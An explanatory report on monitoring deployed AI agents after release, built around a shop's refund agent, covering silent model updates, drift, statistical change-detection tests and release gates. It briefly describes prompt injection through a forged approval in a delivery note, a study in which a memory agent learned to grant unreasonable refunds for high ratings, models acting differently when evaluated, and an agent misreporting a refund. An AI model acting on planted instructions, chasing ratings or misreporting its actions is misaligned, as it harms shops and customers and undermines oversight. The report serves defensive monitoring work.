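# Continuous monitoring of deployed AI agents, and what it costs development teams

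## What changes after an AI agent is deployed, and what monitoring covers

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools. Teams test an agent before deploying it, but the results apply only to the version they tested. After deployment, the agent's model, instructions, data and connected services all change, sometimes without the team doing anything. Continuous monitoring means repeatedly measuring the deployed agent to check whether it still works and is still safe. This takes money and time and delays changes the team wants to make, so teams have to decide how much monitoring is worth doing.

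An online shop might use a customer-service agent to look up orders and issue refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent finds the purchase in the shop's order system, fetches the refund policy, checks the delivery date against the policy's 30-day limit, calls a payment service to return the money, and writes a reply. The shop lets the agent refund up to $100 by itself and sends larger refunds to a member of staff. Nearly every step depends on something that a different person or company can change, and this division of control is common.

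### The parts of the agent and who can change them

The shop rents its model from a provider. Each request goes to an endpoint, the network address at which the provider serves the model, so the provider can change the model there. How much the provider tells the shop depends on the kind of change. At Google, a customer can ask for a model by an alias such as "gemini-flash-latest", which Google points at a version of its choosing. According to Google's developer release notes, the company moved that alias to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A shop using the alias got a different model on each of those days without changing its own code.

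Asking for a fixed version is safer, but the provider may still send requests to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, then deprecated it on 8 October and began automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Google's cloud platform, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error. For a refund agent, an error is probably better than rerouting, because refunds stop, customers complain, and somebody looks into it. With rerouting, refunds continue under a model that the shop may never have tested.

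Google announced all of these changes, so a team that reads release notes would have known about them. A silent update is a change to a hosted model or its serving software that the provider doesn't announce, so customers can find it only through their own measurements. A new model, announced or not, might count the 30 days from purchase instead of delivery, or offer a refund to someone who only asked where the parcel was.

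The harness is the software around the model: the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request), the handling of context, the default settings and the code that runs tools. The shop's own team makes most of the changes to it and should know about them, but staff may not treat a prompt edit as a software release, even though adding a sentence such as "Be generous with unhappy customers" would clearly affect refunds. Providers own some of the harness too. On 17 September 2026 Google replaced the version of Antigravity, a general-purpose agent that it hosts for customers, and renamed several built-in tools and their parameters. Customers who read only the agent's final text had to update one name. Those who ran the tools on their own machines, or whose code read the agent's individual tool calls, had to adapt to new tool formats. The old version was due to shut down 18 days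 after the replacement. In July Google had also deprecated "temperature", a setting that developers use to make a model's output more or less random.

An integration is a connection from the agent to an outside tool, database or service. The refund agent has at least two, the order system and the payment service, and whoever runs them can change them. A payment company will usually warn its clients before it changes its interface, but the warning may reach only the finance department. If the service starts to expect amounts in cents instead of dollars, a $40 refund becomes 40 cents, and the agent will still tell the customer that $40 was refunded.

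The data the agent retrieves also changes. Staff across the shop edit the policy page, product descriptions and order records, and nobody regards this as changing the agent. Suppose the shop publishes a new policy page that extends the return period to 60 days for Christmas, but leaves the old page online. The agent may fetch either page, so two customers with the same complaint can get different answers.

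Some agents also keep a stored memory, notes on past cases that they consult in later ones. The agent writes these notes, so they change without a release or announcement. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent very similar to the refund agent described here. They ran a service agent with memory through 100 rounds of conversation with users, and every ten rounds they measured how often it behaved unsafely on ten test queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed, although nobody had attacked the agent or changed the model. According to the logs, this happened because the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating for it, and from then on associated refunds with high ratings.

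That is one simulated scenario with few test queries, so it cannot show how often this happens in real shops. In a larger experiment in the same paper, Shao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 cases they wrote by hand, each with a set of past experiences for the agent to draw on. Leading models of the time took the action that had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, none of the models did so. Telling the models to treat memories as references and not as rules lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

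Users' requests also change. When the shop starts selling furniture or opens in another country, the agent gets questions that no test covered. Customers learn from each other which complaints get a quick refund. All of this is drift, which here means any change in an agent's inputs or behaviour since the team last tested it.

Attackers can change their methods at any time after an agent is deployed. Their typical method against agents is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act for them. For example, a customer could write in an order's delivery note that a manager has already approved the refund, and the refund agent would read it. A defence that worked at launch may later fail, because attackers can try variations until one works and then share it. This can happen even if the shop hasn't changed its own software.

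### How fast models change

Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model release in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), published on 18 November by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. Neon scored one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on the firm's general index. Its standard price per token (a fragment of text, the unit in which providers bill) was 25% lower, but it produced about 15% more output tokens per task. The one-point gain is an average, so the new model could apply a particular shop's refund policy better or worse than the old one. Google had made Gemini 4 Argon generally available to developers on 13 October. About five weeks later, Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*.

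A customer-service agent would more likely run on a cheaper, faster model, and those models have been released at a similar pace. Fortune (2026) counted four Gemini Flash models in 106 days up to early September. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, set a target of almost monthly releases (9to5Google, 2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash came out 20 days after 3.7 Flash. A team that needs three weeks for a full round of testing, and began testing 3.7 Flash on its release day, would have finished one day after 3.8 Flash came out.

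Teams don't have to adopt every new model, and some old ones stay available. In September Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, but promised to keep serving those customers until further notice. A team that had stayed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from June 2025, was therefore better protected from a forced change than one that had moved to Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, though this would have been hard to predict.

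### What counts as monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to settle what "post-deployment monitoring" means. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on this work to give a definition and a list of categories. "Post-deployment" is the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" is any type of measurement, continuous or not. The definition covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. It excludes measures of society at large, such as economic trends or how widely people have adopted AI.

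The definition is broad enough to include both a weekly rerun of old test cases and a live alarm on the number of refunds per hour. One workshop attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and Rao and colleagues list the right frequency as an open question. Their six categories, each summed up by a question, apply to the refund agent as follows.

| Category | NIST's question | Example for the refund agent |
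|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of refund decisions that match the shop's policy |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How often calls to the payment service fail |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand why the agent refused them |
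| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether text in a delivery note can trigger a refund |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether the agent honours refund rights under consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether customers writing in a second language get fewer of the refunds due to them |

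The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that miscounts the 30 days has a functionality fault and, in some countries, a compliance fault too. From here on, this report focuses mainly on functionality, security and operations, because a new model or a changed tool can break them overnight and a development team can test all three itself.

Within any category, a team can do three kinds of work. The first is testing a change before it goes live, usually with a regression suite, a fixed set of test tasks that the team reruns whenever something changes. A release gate then blocks the change until the results reach a stated level. This protects customers from faults, but only when the team knows a change is coming. It doesn't protect them from silent updates or from faults that develop in the agent's memory during use.

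Monitoring live behaviour covers those cases. The shop can have staff read a sample of conversations, have an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) score many more, and track totals such as money refunded per day. However, by the time a fault shows up in live traffic, some customers have already encountered it.

Responding to a fault means finding its cause, limiting the damage and, where possible, rolling back to the previous version. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was often unclear. Rollback also requires that the old version still be available. After 8 October 2026, a team that disliked Gemini 3.8 Flash could not return to 3.7 by requesting it, because Google sent those requests to 3.8.

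### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Software teams were monitoring their products long before they used language models. They moved quality checks earlier in development, which engineers call "shifting left", and automated them so that every change triggered tests. Rao and colleagues write that by 2008 the field was coalescing around DevOps, which combines building software with running it. MLOps later did the same for traditional machine learning, and firms now offer "AgentOps" for agents. Rao and colleagues judge that the older tools provide only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

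One reason is that an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, even with the same input and nothing changed in between. A conventional refund program does the same thing every time it gets the same input, so one failed test is a strong sign that something broke. Suppose an agent handles a certain kind of request correctly 95% of the time. It will pass 20 runs in a row about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If its success rate slips to 90%, which doubles its errors, it will still pass all 20 about 12% of the time. Both 20 straight passes and a single failure are therefore weak evidence about whether the agent has changed.

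With conventional software, a team can also pin its dependencies by recording the exact version of each library and keeping a copy, so it can rebuild last month's program and compare it with today's. With a hosted model, the shop has only a name, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. If the earlier model is no longer available, the team cannot rerun it to find out whether the model or something else caused a fault. Rao and colleagues also mention that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. This difficulty has no real counterpart in a conventional refund program.

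### Friction

All this checking has a cost to the development team, and that cost is what "friction" means here. It has five components.

*Waiting* is the time a finished change sits unused while tests run and people approve it. If the shop fixes the 30-day error but the fix takes four days to clear the release gate, customers get wrong answers for four more days.

*Reviewers' labour* is the time people spend reading conversations, deciding whether the agent acted correctly, and writing new test cases. For refunds, this work requires someone who knows the policy well, and that person usually has another job.

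*Computing bills* cover the model calls made during testing, including those of any LLM judge. They grow with the number of tasks and the number of times each task must be repeated because outputs vary. On Artificial Analysis' index, Gemini 4 Neon at its highest effort setting cost $6.44 per task. A suite of 200 such tasks, each run five times, would cost $6,440 every time the team used it. Refund conversations should be much shorter and cheaper than those tasks, but their total cost is calculated the same way.

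*False alarms* are reports of a fault where there is none. Somebody has to investigate each one, so they also add to waiting and labour. A team that has dealt with many false alarms may be slow to act on the next alarm.

*Changes not made* are improvements that a team postpones or drops because checking them would take too much effort. The shop might stay on an older model that handles returns worse, because nobody has a free week to test the new one. This is probably the hardest component to measure, because teams don't log the changes they don't make.

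A team can often lower one component only by raising another. An LLM judge saves labour but adds to the computing bill, and a stricter alarm catches more faults but produces more false alarms. Friction does not include the money the shop loses through missed faults. Checking should reduce that loss, and the team has to weigh the friction against it.

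## Statistical tests that detect a changed model

Statistical tests for silent updates check only whether the model behind an endpoint has changed since an earlier date, such as last week. They don't measure whether a refund agent still applies the shop's policy. Because they check for so little, they can be very cheap to run, at less than a dollar a year for some endpoints.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that providers' terms of use allow unannounced updates to the model, its safety filters, its default settings or its infrastructure.

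### The GPT-4 study of 2023

An obvious way to check whether a model has changed is to give it the same test twice. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the study's original version, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought these figures to a wide audience.

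However, all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary on the study, added a test on 500 composite numbers. The March version answered "prime" almost every time and the June version "composite", and in most cases neither did the arithmetic. On this reading, the model guessed differently but had lost no ability. The commentary also criticized the study's programming test, which failed the June version for putting extra text around its code and never checked whether the code was correct.

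Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because it no longer reasoned step by step when asked to. The March version did better here than in the critics' test, probably because many of the added composites were even or ended in 5, whereas the critics had left out composites with small factors.

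Both sides agreed that the behaviour had changed, and the commentary accepted that this can break a product even if the model's ability is intact. But the exam has drawbacks as a monitoring method. Its result depended heavily on which numbers the researchers chose. It also compared two versions that OpenAI had publicly labelled with dates, so it did not uncover a silent update. Exams are also expensive to repeat. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

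### Comparing two distributions

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The tester sends the same set of prompts to the endpoint in two different weeks and collects the answers. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, where P is the distribution of answers last week, meaning how likely each possible answer was, and Q is the distribution this week. The tester rejects this hypothesis if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

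The test has to compare distributions because identical requests get varying answers even when nothing has changed. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. With logits z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the token with the highest score. At temperature 0 the software should pick that token every time, but answers still vary. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, names varying batch size as the main reason nearly all endpoints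 give varying answers at temperature 0. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. After it rewrote the software so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Gao and colleagues measured how alike two completions are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count k. If p and p′ are completions from P, and q and q′ are completions from Q, the distance between the two distributions is

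average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q)

The measure is zero when completions from different weeks are as alike as completions from the same week. Using 25 prompts and about 10 completions per prompt, the researchers tried to detect models that they had watermarked or quantized (stored with less precise numbers, which makes them cheaper to run). At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real change) was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could draw P from their own copy. Eleven endpoints failed the test, and an audit cost less than $1.

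In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had less success with the method. It detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software.

### Log probability tracking

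Chauvin and colleagues found that a model's log probabilities are a richer signal than its text. Some providers return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates for each token. These are natural logarithms, so a probability of 0.61 becomes about −0.5. Each output token then gives up to 20 measurements, while a text-based test gets one word. The method has six steps.

1. Send the endpoint a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and request one token of output with its log probabilities.
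2. Repeat this N times to get the earlier sample, and N times again for the later one.
3. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, fill the gap with the lowest value on that list, since the token's true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log probabilities within each sample. Call the averages aᵢ for the earlier sample and bᵢ for the later one.
5. Compute the distance S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where n is the number of different tokens seen.
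6. Use a permutation test to decide whether S is larger than noise would produce.

Suppose three tokens appear, with averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90 last week and −0.62, −1.05 and −2.93 this week. The differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so S is 0.10. Whether that is large depends on how noisy the endpoint is. To account for the noise, the permutation test pools all 2N lists, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of N and computes S again, many times over. If nothing has changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, and the real S should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one. If it is below a chosen level such as 0.05, the tester concludes that something has changed.

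The one-letter prompt "x" can reveal a change in a model that handles refunds, because fine-tuning (further training) or quantization typically affects all of a model's weights, which also shifts the probabilities of whatever follows "x". Chauvin and colleagues tried prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest improved detection by only about one percentage point.

To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each, 290 in all. They fine-tuned some variants for 1 to 512 steps, using one example per step, and trained either the whole model or a small add-on, a technique called LoRA. In other variants, they deleted some of the weights or added random noise to them. They tested each variant against its original 1,000 times, with ten samples per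 prompt from each model, and also tested each original against itself 1,000 times.

The detection score in the table is the probability that a test on a changed model gives a larger distance than a test on an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Tokens per test (input / output) | Detection score | Cost per year, sampling hourly |
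|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 28 / 20 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Exam of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 210,000 / 9,900 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 29,000 / 20,000 | 0.670 | $146 |

The exam came fairly close to log probability tracking, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.802 to 0.944 for the exam, 0.864 to 0.958 for log probability tracking). They differ mainly in price. The yearly figures cover one sample per prompt per hour, so the cheap method needs ten hours to collect ten new samples. Model equality testing probably did worse than in Gao and colleagues' trials because many TinyChange variants differ from the original far less than a quantized model does.

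Log probability tracking was clearly the best method for detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the exam required one in 16 to be deleted and model equality testing required half. No method was good at detecting short LoRA training, which moves the weights thousands of times less than ordinary fine-tuning does. The models were also small by commercial standards, and the same researchers designed the benchmark and the winning method.

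### Border inputs

Most endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called B3IT, which relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied or nearly tied as the most likely next token.

The temperature formula shows why prompts with tied top tokens are useful. Suppose two tokens have equal logits, so that each comes up half the time, and an update then raises one logit by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the shop would need hundreds of thousands of requests to notice. At temperature 0.001, its share rises to 99.995%, and a handful of requests is enough. With an ordinary prompt, where one token has a clear lead, a low temperature hides the change because the model picks the same token every time, before and after the update. Chauvin and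 colleagues proved more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change in the weights grows without limit if the top tokens are tied (for almost every direction of change) and falls to zero if they are not.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and batching noise seem to produce plenty of prompts that behave like ties. To find them, the tester sends an endpoint many very short prompts, three times each at temperature 0, and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then samples five of these border inputs 50 times each as a reference. A later check samples each input three times, for a total of 15 requests. An evenly split prompt will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, but all five prompts will do so in only about one check in a thousand.

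On an enlarged TinyChange with nine models, this method scored 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At a similar cost, the best text-only rival, a version of model equality testing run at temperature 0, scored 0.61. Reaching 0.88 with that rival cost $67 a year.

The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They tried 1,000 prompts on each endpoint and found at least one border input on 73% of them. The share rose to 78% when they tried 2,000 prompts and included models that must produce some reasoning before they answer. They excluded endpoints that averaged more than $0.50 per million tokens, so it isn't clear how well the method works on the most expensive models. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token never reached the customer.

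### Why repeated checks need a different threshold

A 5% chance of a false alarm is tolerable in a test that a team runs once. If the team runs an independent test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95^52). If it tests every hour, it should expect about 438 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the tests would also miss small changes that give weak evidence week after week.

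E-values let a team combine such evidence. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data so that its average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. It resembles the payout on a $1 bet that something has changed. If nothing has, the bet returns at most $1 on average, and if something has, the money tends to grow. Multiplying the e-values of successive checks is like reinvesting the winnings. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that the running product ever reaches c is at most 1/c. A team that raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often it checks. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) stresses that this holds even if the tester stops as soon as the product crosses the threshold, as a monitoring team does.

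*The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) includes the formula e = a × p^(a−1), which turns a p-value into an e-value for any a between 0 and 1. With a = ½ it becomes 1/(2√p). Suppose four weekly checks give p-values of 0.20, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.02. The e-values are about 1.1, 2.9, 2.0 and 3.5, and their product is 23, so the alarm goes off in the fourth week, although no single result was striking. A week with a p-value of 0.6 would have multiplied the product by 0.65 and delayed the alarm.

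*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah et al., 2026) presents a monitoring service built on this principle. Every few hours, the service sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, which usually takes less than ten minutes, and turns the first token of each reply into a vector. These vectors form the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare a new fingerprint with the baseline, the service computes an "energy distance" for each prompt, which is twice the average distance between vectors from different fingerprints minus the average distances within each fingerprint. It adds up these energy distances and uses a permutation test to get a p-value. It then combines all the p-values since the baseline using e-value methods. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the service records a change and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

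In trials on their own server, Leshin and colleagues switched to a different model family, upgraded the version, replaced the serving software and quantized the model. The next fingerprint detected each of these changes. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 hourly fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. There were no false alarms, but the trials were short and included few changes. The design may also have a weakness. Ville's inequality requires each new e-value to average at most 1 given the earlier ones, but every comparison uses the same baseline, so an unusual baseline sample would make all later p-values too low. A team copying the method would benefit from measuring its false-alarm rate on an endpoint it controls.

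### What monitoring of commercial endpoints found

The largest field study used log probability tracking. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. For each endpoint, they repeatedly compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This rule is deliberately strict, but unlike e-values, it does not guarantee a false-alarm rate.

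The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at 7 providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, or roughly one every 14 months. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public and fixed. Open-weight models made up most of the sample, but this only partly explains the figure. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which accounted for all the changes to proprietary models, together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.27 a year per endpoint. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 a year per endpoint. The researchers detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

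In June and July 2025, the researchers had asked several providers whether earlier suspected changes were real and what had changed. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the 37 changes therefore has a confirmed cause.

Smaller studies give some idea of the causes. Before their search of the 131, the B3IT researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. That would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year, though a rate based on eight events is very uncertain. One of the eight matched an entry in the provider Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who didn't read the changelog would have had no warning. Leshin and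 colleagues' service also flagged a change at Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

Leshin and colleagues also followed one open-weight model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, at several providers in November 2025. They saw no changes at Moonshot, which created the model, but at DeepInfra nearly every new fingerprint set off an alarm. An endpoint like that may be constantly routing requests among differing machines. If so, testing whether it has changed since last week won't give a useful answer, and the shop would probably do best to choose another provider.

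### What an alarm means for a particular agent

Log probability tracking is the cheapest and most sensitive of these methods, but many endpoints don't support it. Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and only 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own service.

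Text-based tests remain affordable on current models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, five simple questions, such as choosing a number or a colour from a list. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the tally of answers can identify a model. After a one-time reference sample of 5,000 requests, a check took 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced. More than 99.5% of decisions were correct for those four models, but this figure barely reflects false alarms, because only one comparison in 16 involved an unchanged model.

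A real change may still be harmless. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left five small models unchanged and added only a system prompt, which in the mildest case was a single blank space. Model equality testing flagged the model as different in 10 of 15 trials (67%), and a second text-based test did so in 8 (53%). For a customer comparing an endpoint with its own past behaviour, these would not strictly be false alarms, since something did change, but a blank space is unlikely to affect the outcome of a refund request.

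Wang and colleagues' own test measures behaviour that matters more to an agent. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar services, and records which one it picks. With 20 such situations and 50 tries at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised a false alarm in 1 of the 15 system-prompt trials (7%). It costs less than $1 per endpoint. They designed it to compare a reseller's endpoint with a trusted copy of the model, but a shop could use last month's answers from its own endpoint as the reference. However, the calendar service a model prefers doesn't show whether it can still count 30 days correctly.

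The size of a detected change also doesn't reliably indicate its consequences. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on a set of programming tasks (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart but had nearly the same accuracy, often because both endpoints failed most of the tasks in different ways.

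Changes that a test misses may matter more. A method that reads only the first token will not detect that a provider has made the model end its answers sooner. Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. Wang and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly sent part of its traffic to GPT-5.4-mini instead of GPT-5.4, and their test missed the swap even when 60% of requests went to the smaller model. During Anthropic's serving faults of 2025, the share of one model's requests that were affected peaked at 16%. None of these methods covers the shop's own prompts, tools, policy pages or stored memory, because the test requests go straight to the model.

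An alarm therefore shows that something changed at the provider, but not what changed or whether it affects the agent's task. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their method to trigger more thorough checks. At the average rate in their field study, alarms would give the shop an extra reason to rerun its regression suite about once a year. The monitoring would cost cents or a few dollars, and nearly all of the work would be running the suite and reading the results.

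## Repeated test suites: what breaks when a model is replaced

When a provider changes the shop's model, or the shop plans to switch models itself, the team needs to know whether refunds still work. Teams usually rerun a regression suite and compare the results with the old version's. They then use a release gate to decide, based on that comparison, whether to release the new version. Both tools come from ordinary software testing. But with an agent, the team needs many runs to tell a real change from luck, and the average score can improve even when some tasks that used to work now fail.

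### From written requirements to a release gate

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a procedure for teams that depend on a hosted model. The team first writes a production contract, which lists what the model must do and sets a measurable pass mark for each requirement. In the paper's example, an assistant that writes backend code must pass more than 95% of the tests on its database code, produce valid JSON (structured text that other programs read) every time, and have no violations in security tests. Part of a contract for the refund agent might look like this.

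| Risk group | Requirement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Return period | Counts 30 days from delivery | 95% of runs |
| Payment requests | Sends the amount in the format the payment service expects | 100% of runs |
| Spending limit | Passes refunds above $100 to staff | No violations |
| Planted instructions | Ignores approvals written in delivery notes | No violations |

The team scores each group separately because an overall score would hide the rare, expensive faults. An agent that handles 980 of 1,000 ordinary requests correctly but acts on all ten forged approvals still scores 97% overall.

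A test for the first row could consist of a customer's messages, a made-up order record with a delivery date 29 days ago, and a check that the agent asked the payment service for exactly $40. Checking the payment request is safer than checking the reply, because the agent may tell the customer it has paid when it hasn't. The suite runs each test several times. It also records the model's name and the time, so the team can connect a change in results to a change of model.

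If any group misses its pass mark, the gate blocks the update and starts a review. The team can then rewrite the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and run the suite again. If the provider has already replaced the model, the gate can't block the change, and the shop has to move to another model or have staff handle refunds until it has a fix.

Checking whether an agent meets a pass mark takes enough runs to estimate its success rate. If the agent formats a payment request correctly five times out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more takes 299 runs without a failure. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore gives the gate a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the confidence interval around the measured rate includes the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 85% and the agent succeeds in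 45 of 50 runs. The interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same 90% success rate, 100 runs are still too few, and 200 are just enough for a pass. The team has to decide whether an inconclusive result blocks the release, based on how much risk it accepts.

### A small trial of the procedure

Chishti and colleagues tried their procedure on seven of Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts covering login functions, data validation and structured output. They entered each prompt by hand in Claude's web interface three to five times, and checked the results partly with automated tests and partly by reading them.

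The login functions and SQL functions (code that queries a database) stayed stable from model to model, but the JSON tasks did not. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list of items, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Any of these could break a program that expected the old format, even if the answer was sensible. A single score for code quality could easily have hidden these differences, so the trial supports scoring each category separately.

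The trial is weak evidence for anything more precise. With about eight prompts per category, each model had roughly 25 to 40 runs per category, so only large differences would stand out. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set the pass marks by intuition. They also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They read this as a sign of a silent update, but ordinary variation between runs could have produced the same result. They worked by hand, outside any company's release process, so the trial gives no estimate of how long a gate would delay a team or how often it would block a harmless update.

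### Better on average, worse on some tasks

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a suite has 1,000 tasks, of which the old model passes 900 and the new one passes 920. The new model may have fixed 80 tasks and broken 60. It is better on average, but customers who rely on those 60 tasks now see failures they didn't see before.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a recent example of a model that improved overall but got worse in one respect. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it scored 59 on the firm's general index, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. But on questions it could not answer correctly, Carbon guessed 11% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know, compared with 4% for Argon. According to the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a reduction in such guesses had been one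 of the main reasons for Argon's own gains.

The loss barely affects the index because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the guessing rate a weight of 5%. An increase of seven percentage points therefore lowers the total by about 0.35 points. A shop might give guessing much more weight. If a customer asks whether a kettle's lid contains latex and the product page doesn't mention it, the right answer is "I don't know", and a guess could hurt somebody.

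These rates don't show which questions flipped. Each model's rate counts only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the rates also cover different sets of questions. Carbon's 11% is at high reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page lists it at 4% at medium effort, the same as Argon at high effort. A team that tested Carbon at one effort level and deployed it at another could get a different guessing rate than it measured. Most teams couldn't test Carbon at all when these scores came out, because Google had at first given access only to selected cybersecurity defenders (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*).

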